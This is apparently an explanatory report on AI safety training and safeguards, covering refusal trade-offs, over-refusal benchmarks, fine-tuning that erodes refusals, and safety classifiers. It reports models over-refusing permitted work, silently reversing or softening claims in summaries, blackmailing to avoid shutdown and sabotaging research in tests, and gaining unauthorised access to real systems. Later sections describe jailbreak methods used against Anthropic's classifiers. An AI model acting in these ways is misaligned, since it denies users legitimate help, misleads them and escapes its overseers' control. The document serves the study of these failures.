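OpenAI compared safe completion with refusal training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests but gave unsafe answers slightly more often to malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think these answers were mostly less severe. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and rated a third fewer clearly unsafe. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful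 in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious variant that refuses the same requests but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to each refusal. This would make refusals more useful, but it wouldn't correct mistaken ones.

### Why the errors trade off

A model can't always tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so extra caution, such as a lower classifier threshold, stops more harmful responses but also causes more refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows this trade-off without any change to the weights. With no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the consumer app's system prompt, which includes safety instructions, it gave harmless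 responses to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones.

Comparing different models gives a less tidy picture. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between the two errors (r = −0.03). These are five of their results on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that look unsafe:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
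|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

A model is on the Pareto frontier if every other model that refuses fewer harmless requests answers more harmful ones, and vice versa. Of the five models compared, DeepSeek, Qwen and Falcon are on it. Llama is not, because Qwen makes fewer errors of both kinds. Airavata refuses two-fifths of harmless requests and still answers more than a tenth of harmful ones, so a developer could reduce both errors a great deal before reducing one meant increasing the other.

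The frontier does not show which model is best. A program that refused every request would also be on it, because no model can comply with fewer harmful requests. The measurements are also uneven. The two judge models that Al Hasan and Biswas used agreed closely about over-refusal but differed substantially about harmful compliance, and most of the models they tested are small and fairly old.

A more capable model may improve the trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. Enlarging Beam's safety teacher cut over-refusal by 48.7% and the pass rate on harmful requests by only 3.1%, both in relative terms. If the smaller teacher had refused 30% of harmless requests and had a pass rate of 90% on harmful ones, the larger would have refused about 15% and had a pass rate of about 87%. Most developers would probably accept that trade-off.

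### Beam's results

Over all 15 categories of Reflection AI's conversational test, Beam refused or pivoted on 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection AI places this on the Pareto frontier of the open-weight models it compared, with the highest rate of refusing or pivoting on harmful requests. The results by level show where the errors are:

| Level | Correct behaviour | Beam's rate |
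|---|---|---|
| C1, clearly harmless | Comply | 87.7% |
| C2, grey but permissible | Comply | 70.8% |
| C3, grey but harmful | Refuse or pivot | 83.4% |
| C4, clearly harmful | Refuse or pivot | 94.7% |

Beam does worst on permissible grey requests, failing nearly three in ten. It also fails about one in eight clearly harmless requests, which is harder to excuse. This may be partly because every longer conversation contains at least one harmful turn, and a model may be more likely to refuse a harmless question that comes right after one.

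The scoring is deliberately strict in both directions. Any answer to a harmful request fails, even one that leaves out every dangerous detail, as does any pivot on a harmless request, even one the user finds useful. The test is therefore a poor way to compare Beam with a model trained on safe completions, whose careful overview would fail at C3 even if it added nothing to a criminal's abilities.

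Beam looks far less cautious in ordinary use. Reflection AI ran it on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Beam refused 2.3% of them and pivoted on 1.1%. The other open-weight models refused between 1.7% and 4.3%.

Both sets of results can be right because few ordinary prompts come near a harm category. The proportions below are invented, apart from Beam's rates on sensitive requests:

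| Type of prompt | Number in 1,000 | Share declined | Number declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to do with harm | 940 | 1% | 9.4 |
| Sensitive but harmless | 40 | 18.5% | 7.4 |
| Harmful | 20 | 88.9% | 17.8 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.5% | 34.6 |

A model that wrongly declines 18.5% of sensitive but harmless requests could thus decline about 3.5% of all requests, close to Beam's 3.4%. Reflection AI concludes that Beam's caution on sensitive subjects does not extend to general requests, and the WildChat figures support that. They do not show that the refusals were correct, because nobody labelled the prompts as harmful or harmless. They also poorly represent users whose work mostly involves sensitive subjects. A nurse on a toxicology ward or a social worker who deals with abuse would see refusal rates much closer to those in the conversational test.

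### Over-refusal benchmarks

XSTest, the first benchmark dedicated to over-refusal, has 250 handwritten safe prompts, many containing words that sound dangerous. *OR-Bench* (2024) scaled the idea up to 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and added 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. It also calls refusal "a false binary", because a model can respond without refusing or giving the harmful answer.

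In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models on these and newer sets, and counted a refusal only when two judge models agreed. These are the refusals that five of the models wrote themselves:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
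| XSTest (harmless) | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset (harmless) | 6.2% | 32.8% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 7.0% |
| FalseReject (harmless) | 15.7% | 45.2% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 15.2% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 80.8% | 97.8% | 82.1% | 97.4% | 94.9% |

XSTest no longer separates these models, but FalseReject, published in 2025, still does. Haiku 4.5 refuses the most in every row, for both harmful and harmless requests. Gemini 3 Flash refuses far fewer harmless requests than Gemini 3.1 Pro and only slightly fewer harmful ones. GPT-5.6 sol has a refusal rate of 82.1%, but the other 18% may include partial answers without dangerous detail, which are not counted as refusals.

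The figures for Opus 5 leave out requests that Anthropic's separate classifier stopped. The classifier stopped another 17.4% of requests on the hard subset of OR-Bench, nearly three-quarters of the mistaken refusals there. Anthropic's own test of Opus 5 without a system prompt gave an over-refusal rate of 0.09%. Anthropic used different prompts and switched off its additional production safeguards, so both numbers can be accurate, but Jordan's is closer to what a user with a difficult request would experience.

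Counting refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases distorts the results further. This method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% across all the prompts, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers. It gave Opus 5 a rate of 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%, because Opus 5 refuses in more conversational language.

### Softening a text without saying so

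Safety training can also make a model misreport harmful text, which refusal counts do not detect. Suppose a fact-checker asks for a summary of a leaflet that claims it is safe to mix cleaning products, and the model's summary describes the leaflet as warning against it. A judge looking for refusals would count the answer as helpful, and the fact-checker would not find out that the leaflet is dangerous.

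Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested 22 versions of models from eight families for this. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents. The two documents in a pair were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what models generally believe in one and contradicted it in the other. The models had to summarise both. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The main measure is

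FaithGap = faithful share when the claim agrees − faithful share when it conflicts

Every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at about 99% against 66.7%. But its most common failure on safety subjects was an open refusal, and it rarely reversed a claim, so a large gap doesn't always mean silent changes.

The clearest evidence of silent changes comes from Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released versions from different training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter version summarised 90.9% of the conflicting safety documents faithfully and reversed the claim in 6.2%. After direct preference optimisation, it summarised 36.3% faithfully and reversed the claim in 46.9% without telling the reader. The researchers think that training on preference data penalises a model more for repeating a harmful claim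 than for getting a summary wrong.

It is less certain how much of this comes from safety training in particular. Zahraei and colleagues trained a smaller model with and without safety data. Removing the data made summaries on safety subjects more faithful, by 7.5 points after preference optimisation, but the gap across all subjects fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. The models also altered claims about mathematics and plain facts, so training a model to prefer true statements may be enough to make it misreport false ones.

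The documents were also artificial, written as the conclusions of large studies. Seven models were unfaithful in 37% to 46% of their direct summaries of 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. They mostly weakened claims, for example by writing "claims" where the post had stated something as fact, and almost never reversed them. Some readers would welcome the weaker wording, but it is a problem for a doctor extracting what a patient reported, or anyone else who needs to know exactly what a source contains.

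Telling the models to be faithful helped most of the fifteen but made five worse. Reversing the preference data, so that faithful summaries of conflicting documents were preferred, roughly halved the gap.

Hidden interventions also make it harder for users to trust a system that is working normally. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's apology for hiding safeguards in Fable 5 from users. The company had hidden them so that it could target them narrowly, with few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and accepted that visible safeguards, which are easier to work around, would catch more harmless requests for a while.

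### Which error is worse

The main argument for caution is that answering a dangerous request can do far more harm than refusing a harmless one. A person who gets a mistaken refusal can rephrase the question, look elsewhere or ask a colleague, but nobody can undo a chemical attack. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that it knew would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic said that the model's cybersecurity skills could cause serious damage, and that conservative safeguards allowed a safe release sooner. The safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A developer that starts out too strict can also relax its rules as it learns more, but a developer that starts out too lenient may not discover its mistake until it has contributed to a disaster.

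Critics of over-refusal reply that it does a lot of harm, and to the wrong people. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, outside testers found that Fable 5 declined about 35% of the tasks in one benchmark of long professional work and nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in another set of tests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) adds that one refusal can stop an automated research pipeline. Explaining the reason for a request may not help either. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models refused more questions about criminal law when the prompt stated a legal authority for asking.

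Over-refusal can also be discriminatory. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and the older Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Over-refusal can be a safety failure too, if the dizzy cleaner gets no advice or a hospital's security team can't get help fixing a flaw that attackers already know about.

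A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Reinforcement learning made Beam's safety teacher decline about seven more of every hundred harmful requests and nine more of every hundred harmless ones. Let q be the share of sensitive requests that are harmful, H the cost of helping with one of those, and R the cost of refusing a harmless one. The extra caution is worthwhile if

0.07 · q · H > 0.09 · (1 − q) · R

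H has to be about 130 times R if one sensitive request in a hundred is harmful, and about 13,000 times R if one in ten thousand is. The harm from helping someone make a nerve agent could easily meet either threshold, while the harm from helping someone open a padlock probably meets neither. H includes only the harm that the answer adds, so it is smaller if the person could find the same information in a library or get past the refusal by rewording the request.

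Both sides are therefore often right, but about different subjects. A developer should accept many mistaken refusals to prevent one dangerous answer about weapons of mass destruction, but very few to prevent one about cleaning products. Beam declined 96.0% of harmful requests for adult sexual content but only 83.3% of those about biological weapons. The severity of the harms would justify the reverse order, even if some of the answers about biological weapons left out the dangerous details, which the scoring does not take into account.

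## How firmly post-training safety holds

Refusal rates like Beam's measure how a model behaves as released, on the kinds of request the tester thought to include. But customers often train a released model further, and users ask for things no tester anticipated. Whether safety training still works then depends on two properties that people often treat as one: durability, meaning that safe behaviour survives further training, and generalisation, meaning that it extends to cases unlike the training examples.

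Suppose again that a developer has trained a model to refuse help with paper aeroplanes. The refusal is durable if the model still refuses after a company fine-tunes it on recipes. The refusal generalises if the developer trained the model only on English chats and it also refuses in Korean. A model can have either property without the other. For example, a refusal that works in every language might disappear after an hour of training on recipes.

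### The thin-layer hypothesis

One explanation for fragile refusals is that safety training leaves nearly all of a model's knowledge and skills intact and adds only a small change that makes it decline certain requests. If so, a little further training could remove the refusals without making the model less capable.

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on how firmly post-training safety holds, much of which dates from 2023 and 2024. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues used harmful examples to undo the safety training of a Llama 2 model without damaging its general reasoning. Qi and colleagues then showed that even harmless examples could weaken refusals. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, and Qi, Panda and colleagues argued that safety training affects only the first few tokens of an answer.

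The first tokens matter because a model writes each token in light of the ones before it, so an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Suppose that a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time when it gets a harmful request, and goes on to give a harmful answer in 95% of the remaining cases. It then answers harmfully 1.9% of the time. If later training lowers the 98% to 60%, the rate jumps to 38%. A model that had also learned to stop partway, and so gave a harmful answer after only 20% of bad openings, would go from 0.4% to 8%. (All these numbers are invented.)

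In 2026, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless examples that tend to weaken safety, then compared the fine-tuned models' token probabilities on harmful requests with those of the original models. The probabilities had changed most at the start of the answer.

They also looked for the directions behind refusal. At each layer, a model represents text as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers took 100 harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and calculated

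v = average activations on the harmful answers − average activations on the refusals

The further a new set of activations lies along v, the more the model leans towards complying. A similar comparison of harmful and harmless requests gave a direction for recognising harm. In the middle layers of Llama 3, the two directions were almost at right angles, so recognising a harmful request and refusing it seem to be largely separate processes. After harmless fine-tuning, the model leaned much more towards complying with harmful requests, but its activations still clearly separated them from harmless ones, so it apparently answered requests it recognised as harmful.

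Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, all of which it could answer correctly. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Suppressing a single internal feature linked to refusal raised accuracy to 93%, so the model still had the knowledge but was withholding it.

### Where the hypothesis falls short

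Finding a direction that separates two kinds of text does not prove that the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. The Haiku experiment provides stronger evidence of use because changing the feature changed the answers. However, it covers only two-option questions, and Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat it as preliminary.

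The first tokens do not seem to be the whole explanation either. An older method for finding examples that weaken safety uses only the first ten tokens of each answer. Training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples it rated riskiest raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers to 51.25% on one test, compared with 63.75% for the 1,000 DataShield picked. Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the relevant signal comes later in the answer. That is plausible, but the methods also differ in other ways.

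Safety also seems to involve more of the network than a single direction at one layer. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) strengthened and weakened each layer of Llama 3.1 in turn and counted how many safe responses the model gave to harmful requests in 18 languages. Layer 8 mattered in many of the languages, but layers 12 to 14 stood out for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. The researchers also inspected the features in several layers and found that layer 7 responded more to concrete subjects such as bomb-making, and layer 11 more to deception and harmful intent.

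Most of these experiments used models that have about 8 billion parameters and answer immediately. A model that reasons about its policy first has more opportunity to correct a bad start, so its safety may depend less on a few tokens. The hypothesis is about trained refusals and does not apply in the same way to knowledge that filtering has kept out of the weights.

Safety training probably changes a model much less than pretraining does, and it probably mainly affects whether the model answers. "Thin" fairly describes how easily that behavior shifts in small models, but it is misleading if it suggests that all of a model's safety is in one place.

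### How harmless fine-tuning erodes safety

Many developers let customers upload their own data and fine-tune a model that the developer continues to host. A customer with no bad intentions can weaken the model's refusals this way, even if the developer never releases the weights.

The DataShield experiments tested three models: Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions and answers from two public datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, then sent them harmful requests from three benchmarks. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged the responses. These are the rates of harmful answers on one benchmark, DirectHarm4, before and after training on 10,000 Alpaca examples:

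| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on all the examples | After fine-tuning without the riskiest 20% | Share of the increase avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% | 67% |

The same data did far more damage to Qwen 2.5 than to Llama 3. Llama 3's rate still nearly doubled here and rose from 3.5% to 21.5% on another benchmark, HarmBench, so Zhang and colleagues are too generous when they write that it showed no obvious loss of safety. The Llama family does not seem to be more robust in general, because Llama 3.1 did as badly as Qwen 2.5. When the researchers fine-tuned on just 1,000 random Alpaca examples, Llama 3 did worse than Qwen 2.5, at 36.75% compared with 26.25%. They do not explain these differences. For now, a developer cannot predict the damage from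 knowing which model was fine-tuned and has to test each fine-tuned version.

To find the riskiest examples, DataShield gives each one a score before any training takes place:

score = (activations on the example's answer − activations on the model's own answer) · v

A high score means that training on the example would push the model towards complying. Generating the model's own answer to every request would be slow, so the program uses the model's activations at the end of the request instead. It scored 10,000 examples in half an hour on one processor. Because the program requires access to activations, only the hosting company can run it on a closed model.

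The score separates examples very well at the extremes. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on the 1,000 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples cut its rate of harmful answers from 12.75% to 1.5%. The three benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so some of that drop could be due to over-refusal.

The high-scoring examples, which DataShield would remove, tend to have long answers to open questions, and many come from the brainstorming and general question categories. One was a rambling personal essay on parenting, and another explained how to fake an illness to miss school. Low-scoring examples include sorting items into categories, extracting facts from a passage and confirming that cats do not have wings. A customer who wants a good brainstorming assistant may therefore need the high-scoring examples. The published tests do not measure how useful the models remained.

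A classifier that looks for harmful text is a poor substitute for DataShield, because most of the training text is harmless. After Llama 3 was trained on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard 3 ranked safest, it still answered 66.75% of the harmful requests in DirectHarm4, compared with 2% after training on the 1,000 that DataShield ranked safest.

Removing a fifth of the data is often not enough. Llama 3.1's rate after training on Dolly fell from 80.5% to 47%, still more than four times its original rate. The Dolly results for the other two models are harder to trust because the same two rows of figures appear in both models' results, one of them under a different method for each model.

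### Adding safety data

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven specific tasks and found that this weakened safety. Raising the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, from 0.00002 to 0.0002 weakened safety much more in all three models and on most of the tasks. The higher rate also generally improved task accuracy, so a customer who tunes for accuracy alone may unknowingly choose the less safe setting.

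Mixing in random examples from public safety datasets gave inconsistent results and sometimes made safety worse. The researchers then split harmful requests into those the model already refused and those it answered, and paired all of them with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the requests the model had answered worked better in all three models. Reflection AI similarly dropped safety tasks that Beam already handled reliably.

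DataRx turns that split into a finer score and picks the safety examples whose reference answer is furthest from what the model would currently write. When these made up an extra 1% of the data, Llama 3 gave harmful answers 13.7% of the time on average across the seven tasks, compared with 59.23% when the safety examples were picked at random.

An experiment at Google DeepMind gives another reason to prefer adding good examples. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Gemini whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. Its unwanted traits included confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail people in an artificial test. They concluded that these traits came largely from the teacher model that wrote the example answers. Having a different teacher write the answers to some small sets of prompts removed both traits,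 but deleting those prompts did not. They do not know which features of the data carry the traits, so nobody can yet write a filter that reliably removes them.

### The gap between languages

A filter developed on English may miss examples that weaken safety in other languages, because the model layers that matter differ between languages. Li and colleagues built a filter called MMSafe that combines one layer shared by all languages with several specific to each. They drew on more than 400,000 examples in up to 65 languages, fine-tuned four models on the 20% that the filter rated least risky, and tested the models in 16 languages.

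Models trained on data filtered with MMSafe gave on average 60.7% fewer harmful responses than models trained on a random fifth of the data. The best existing filter, which uses a single layer, reduced harmful responses by about 55% and did slightly better than MMSafe on one of the four models. Language-specific layers therefore help, but one well-chosen layer gives most of the benefit.

The choice of data mattered more. For Llama 3, harmful responses fell by 32% to 41% with examples from Aya, a general multilingual dataset, and by 80% to 97% with examples already labelled safe in another dataset. These reductions are not comparable with DataShield's, because MMSafe keeps a fifth of the data and DataShield keeps four-fifths. They are also measured against models fine-tuned on randomly selected data, not against the original model, so they do not show how much safety was lost in fine-tuning.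 The main results pool the languages, which could hide a serious weakness in one of them.

### Whether safety training reaches new situations

Safety training can be tested on how well it generalises across languages, to jailbreaks, and from chatting to acting. Jailbreaks put a forbidden request in a form that the training did not prepare the model to refuse. Nearly all the safety data Anthropic used to train its Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. When tests gave the models tools and a goal in fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

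Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to fix this with several kinds of fine-tuning data. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Situations much like the tests, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
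| Similar situations, with the model also explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right behaviour made surprisingly little difference until the answers also gave reasons. The most interesting result came from the advice data, which is very unlike the tests because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. A model wrote these answers and then rewrote them to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, so the quality of the answers mattered a great deal.

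In separate automated audits, the model trained on advice did best, while training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies, and its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Training on a test can therefore make the test useless as a warning without making the model much safer.

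In another experiment, indirect training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding unused tools and more varied instructions to ordinary chat training gave a smaller improvement. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmlessness, so their persistence is weak evidence of durability and does not show what would happen if a customer fine-tuned the model on Alpaca.

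Some of this success may extend beyond Anthropic's own tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents developing training methods against ten failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Public benchmarks already measure all ten failures.

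Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for another Anthropic team seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Events between the two publications support this view. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The testers had deliberately run the models without their cybersecurity safeguards, so the models' own training was the main restraint on them.

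The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues show that training on some data carries over to dissimilar cases much better than training on other data, but they do not show that it carries over everywhere, and they acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations. They also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and that even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what it believed and what Claude believed. These findings suggest that some of the good behaviour belongs to a character that the model does not always adopt.

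Their main tests also concern harm that a model does on its own initiative, so they give only indirect evidence about whether training on one kind of dangerous request teaches a model to refuse another. To find out, a developer has to leave whole request categories, languages and task types out of safety training, then test the model on them.

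## Classifiers that check a model in use

Developers cannot be sure that safety training will work on requests unlike those in the training data. A safety classifier is a separate check that scores text for harm, so the system can block an exchange even when the assistant would have complied.

### What a classifier reads

Classifiers differ in how much of the exchange they see. A developer that has forbidden help with folding paper aeroplanes could use any of these:

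| Kind | What it reads | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The request, before the assistant answers | A plain request for folding steps | A disguised request |
| Output classifier | The answer, as the assistant writes it | Folding steps, however the user asked for them | Steps in disguised wording |
| Exchange classifier | The request and the answer together | An answer that makes sense only alongside the request | Help spread over several conversations |
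| Probe | The assistant's internal activations | A forbidden subject that the wording hides | Help spread over several conversations |
| Account monitoring | Many exchanges over days or weeks | A user who collects the folds one at a time | A user with several accounts that nobody has linked |

An output classifier usually scores an answer in small batches as the model generates it, so that users don't have to wait for the whole text. It can stop an answer partway through, but the user will already have read the earlier part.

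A classifier's input can include much more than the user's latest message. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic's help page for its strongest public models, the company's classifiers also check files, search results, stored memories and material from connected services. A document the user didn't write can therefore trigger a block.

### Fixed categories and written policies

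Most early classifiers learned a fixed list of harm categories from labelled examples. OpenAI points out that such a classifier is not given the policy behind the labels and has to infer it, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. Llama Guard, WildGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard work this way.

Newer classifiers, like the one in *Shieldstral*, read a written policy each time they run. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a text, then gives a verdict along with its reasoning about how the policy applies. The model in *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2026) can either give a quick verdict or write out its reasoning first. Some models combine built-in risk categories with rules supplied at run time. The classifier in *SingGuard* (2026) has a built-in list of more than 80 risk types, which a developer can narrow, widen or replace at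 run time. IBM's Granite Guardian seems to have moved from built-in categories to supplied rules, since *RePolicy* (2026) describes version 4.1 as judging by whatever criteria the user supplies.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 open classifiers on 79,331 English prompts. They published each model's recall and its precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. Those two figures imply the false-positive rates in the last column:

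| Classifier | Parameters | Source of its rules | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 4 billion | Fixed categories | 84% | 46% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 4 billion | Fixed categories | 47% | 7% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | Fixed categories | 74% | 33% |
| DynaGuard | 8 billion | Written policy | 67% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Fixed categories | 33% | 11% |
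| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | Written policy | 25% | 7% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. This puts Qwen3Guard first, but in strict mode it flagged nearly half of the harmless prompts, which would make a chatbot unusable. Its loose mode is fairer to compare with gpt-oss-safeguard, because both have a false-positive rate of about 7%. In that mode, Qwen3Guard still caught nearly twice as many harmful prompts.

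The test is a poor guide to severe harms, though. About 85% of its prompts come from one collection of toxic and non-toxic web text, labelled using automatic toxicity scores. The test also leaves out cybercrime and weapons. A classifier that ignores swearing would do badly on it but might still be good at detecting requests for a nerve agent.

A classifier that reads a policy also has to apply it correctly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of about 20 rules. The model had to list every rule the conversation broke and no others. In the easiest version, it could judge each rule separately. The second version added exceptions and conditions, so that one rule could cancel or tighten another. The third restated everything using invented concepts, so the model could not rely on what it already knew about safety.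 The best model, GPT-5.5, got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases in the easiest version, 35.3% in the second and 12.9% in the third.

A case fails if the model misjudges any one of the 20 rules. A model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all 20 right in only 54% of cases. A classifier that only has to block or allow can often do so from an incomplete list. The drop to 12.9% is more worrying, because companies do write policies with their own definitions, although few are as strange as the invented ones.

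The ranking of these models also depends on the test. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that its model, also called AdaGuard, beat DynaGuard on one set of policies. On the test set that DynaGuard's researchers built, DynaGuard was more accurate overall but caught only 68.91% of violations, while AdaGuard caught 74.91%.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A dedicated classifier therefore makes sense when the harm is severe, the policy on it is fairly stable, and the developer can get enough labelled examples.

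### Constitutional Classifiers

For dangerous weapons, good examples are scarce, and few developers would want to collect real ones. Anthropic's answer was to write the rules first and have a model produce the examples. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), published that February, describes the steps:

1. **Write the rules.** A "constitution" lists classes of allowed and forbidden content. It allows recipes for mustard, for instance, and forbids recipes for mustard gas.
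2. **Generate conversations.** Claude writes a large number of requests and answers in every class.
3. **Vary them.** Claude translates these into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. **Train the classifiers.** One learns to score requests and another to score answers. The training data also includes harmless requests from a contractor, to limit mistaken blocks.

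When attackers find a new method, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new conversations and retrain.

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 active red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours, by the company's estimate, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one method that drew detailed answers to all ten. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

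The figures people usually quote come from an updated version, which Anthropic tested on 10,000 model-written jailbreak attempts. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not a statistically significant increase. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The 3,000 hours of red-teaming were done on the prototype, not on this version with its low refusal rate.

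Anthropic then put a model guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who succeeded on at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across all the questions.

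Anthropic notes that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real product would be. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and retrained them on what it found.

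### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that later testing exposed. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material and have the assistant put it back together. They could also have the assistant disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request.

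The methods attackers use to get past the classifiers also make the assistant less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one method and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get poor instructions. But the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find other methods that weaken the assistant less.

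The researchers replaced the pair of classifiers with one exchange classifier, which scores the request, then rescores the conversation with each new batch of the answer. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate per attempt roughly halved, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

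### Probes and escalation

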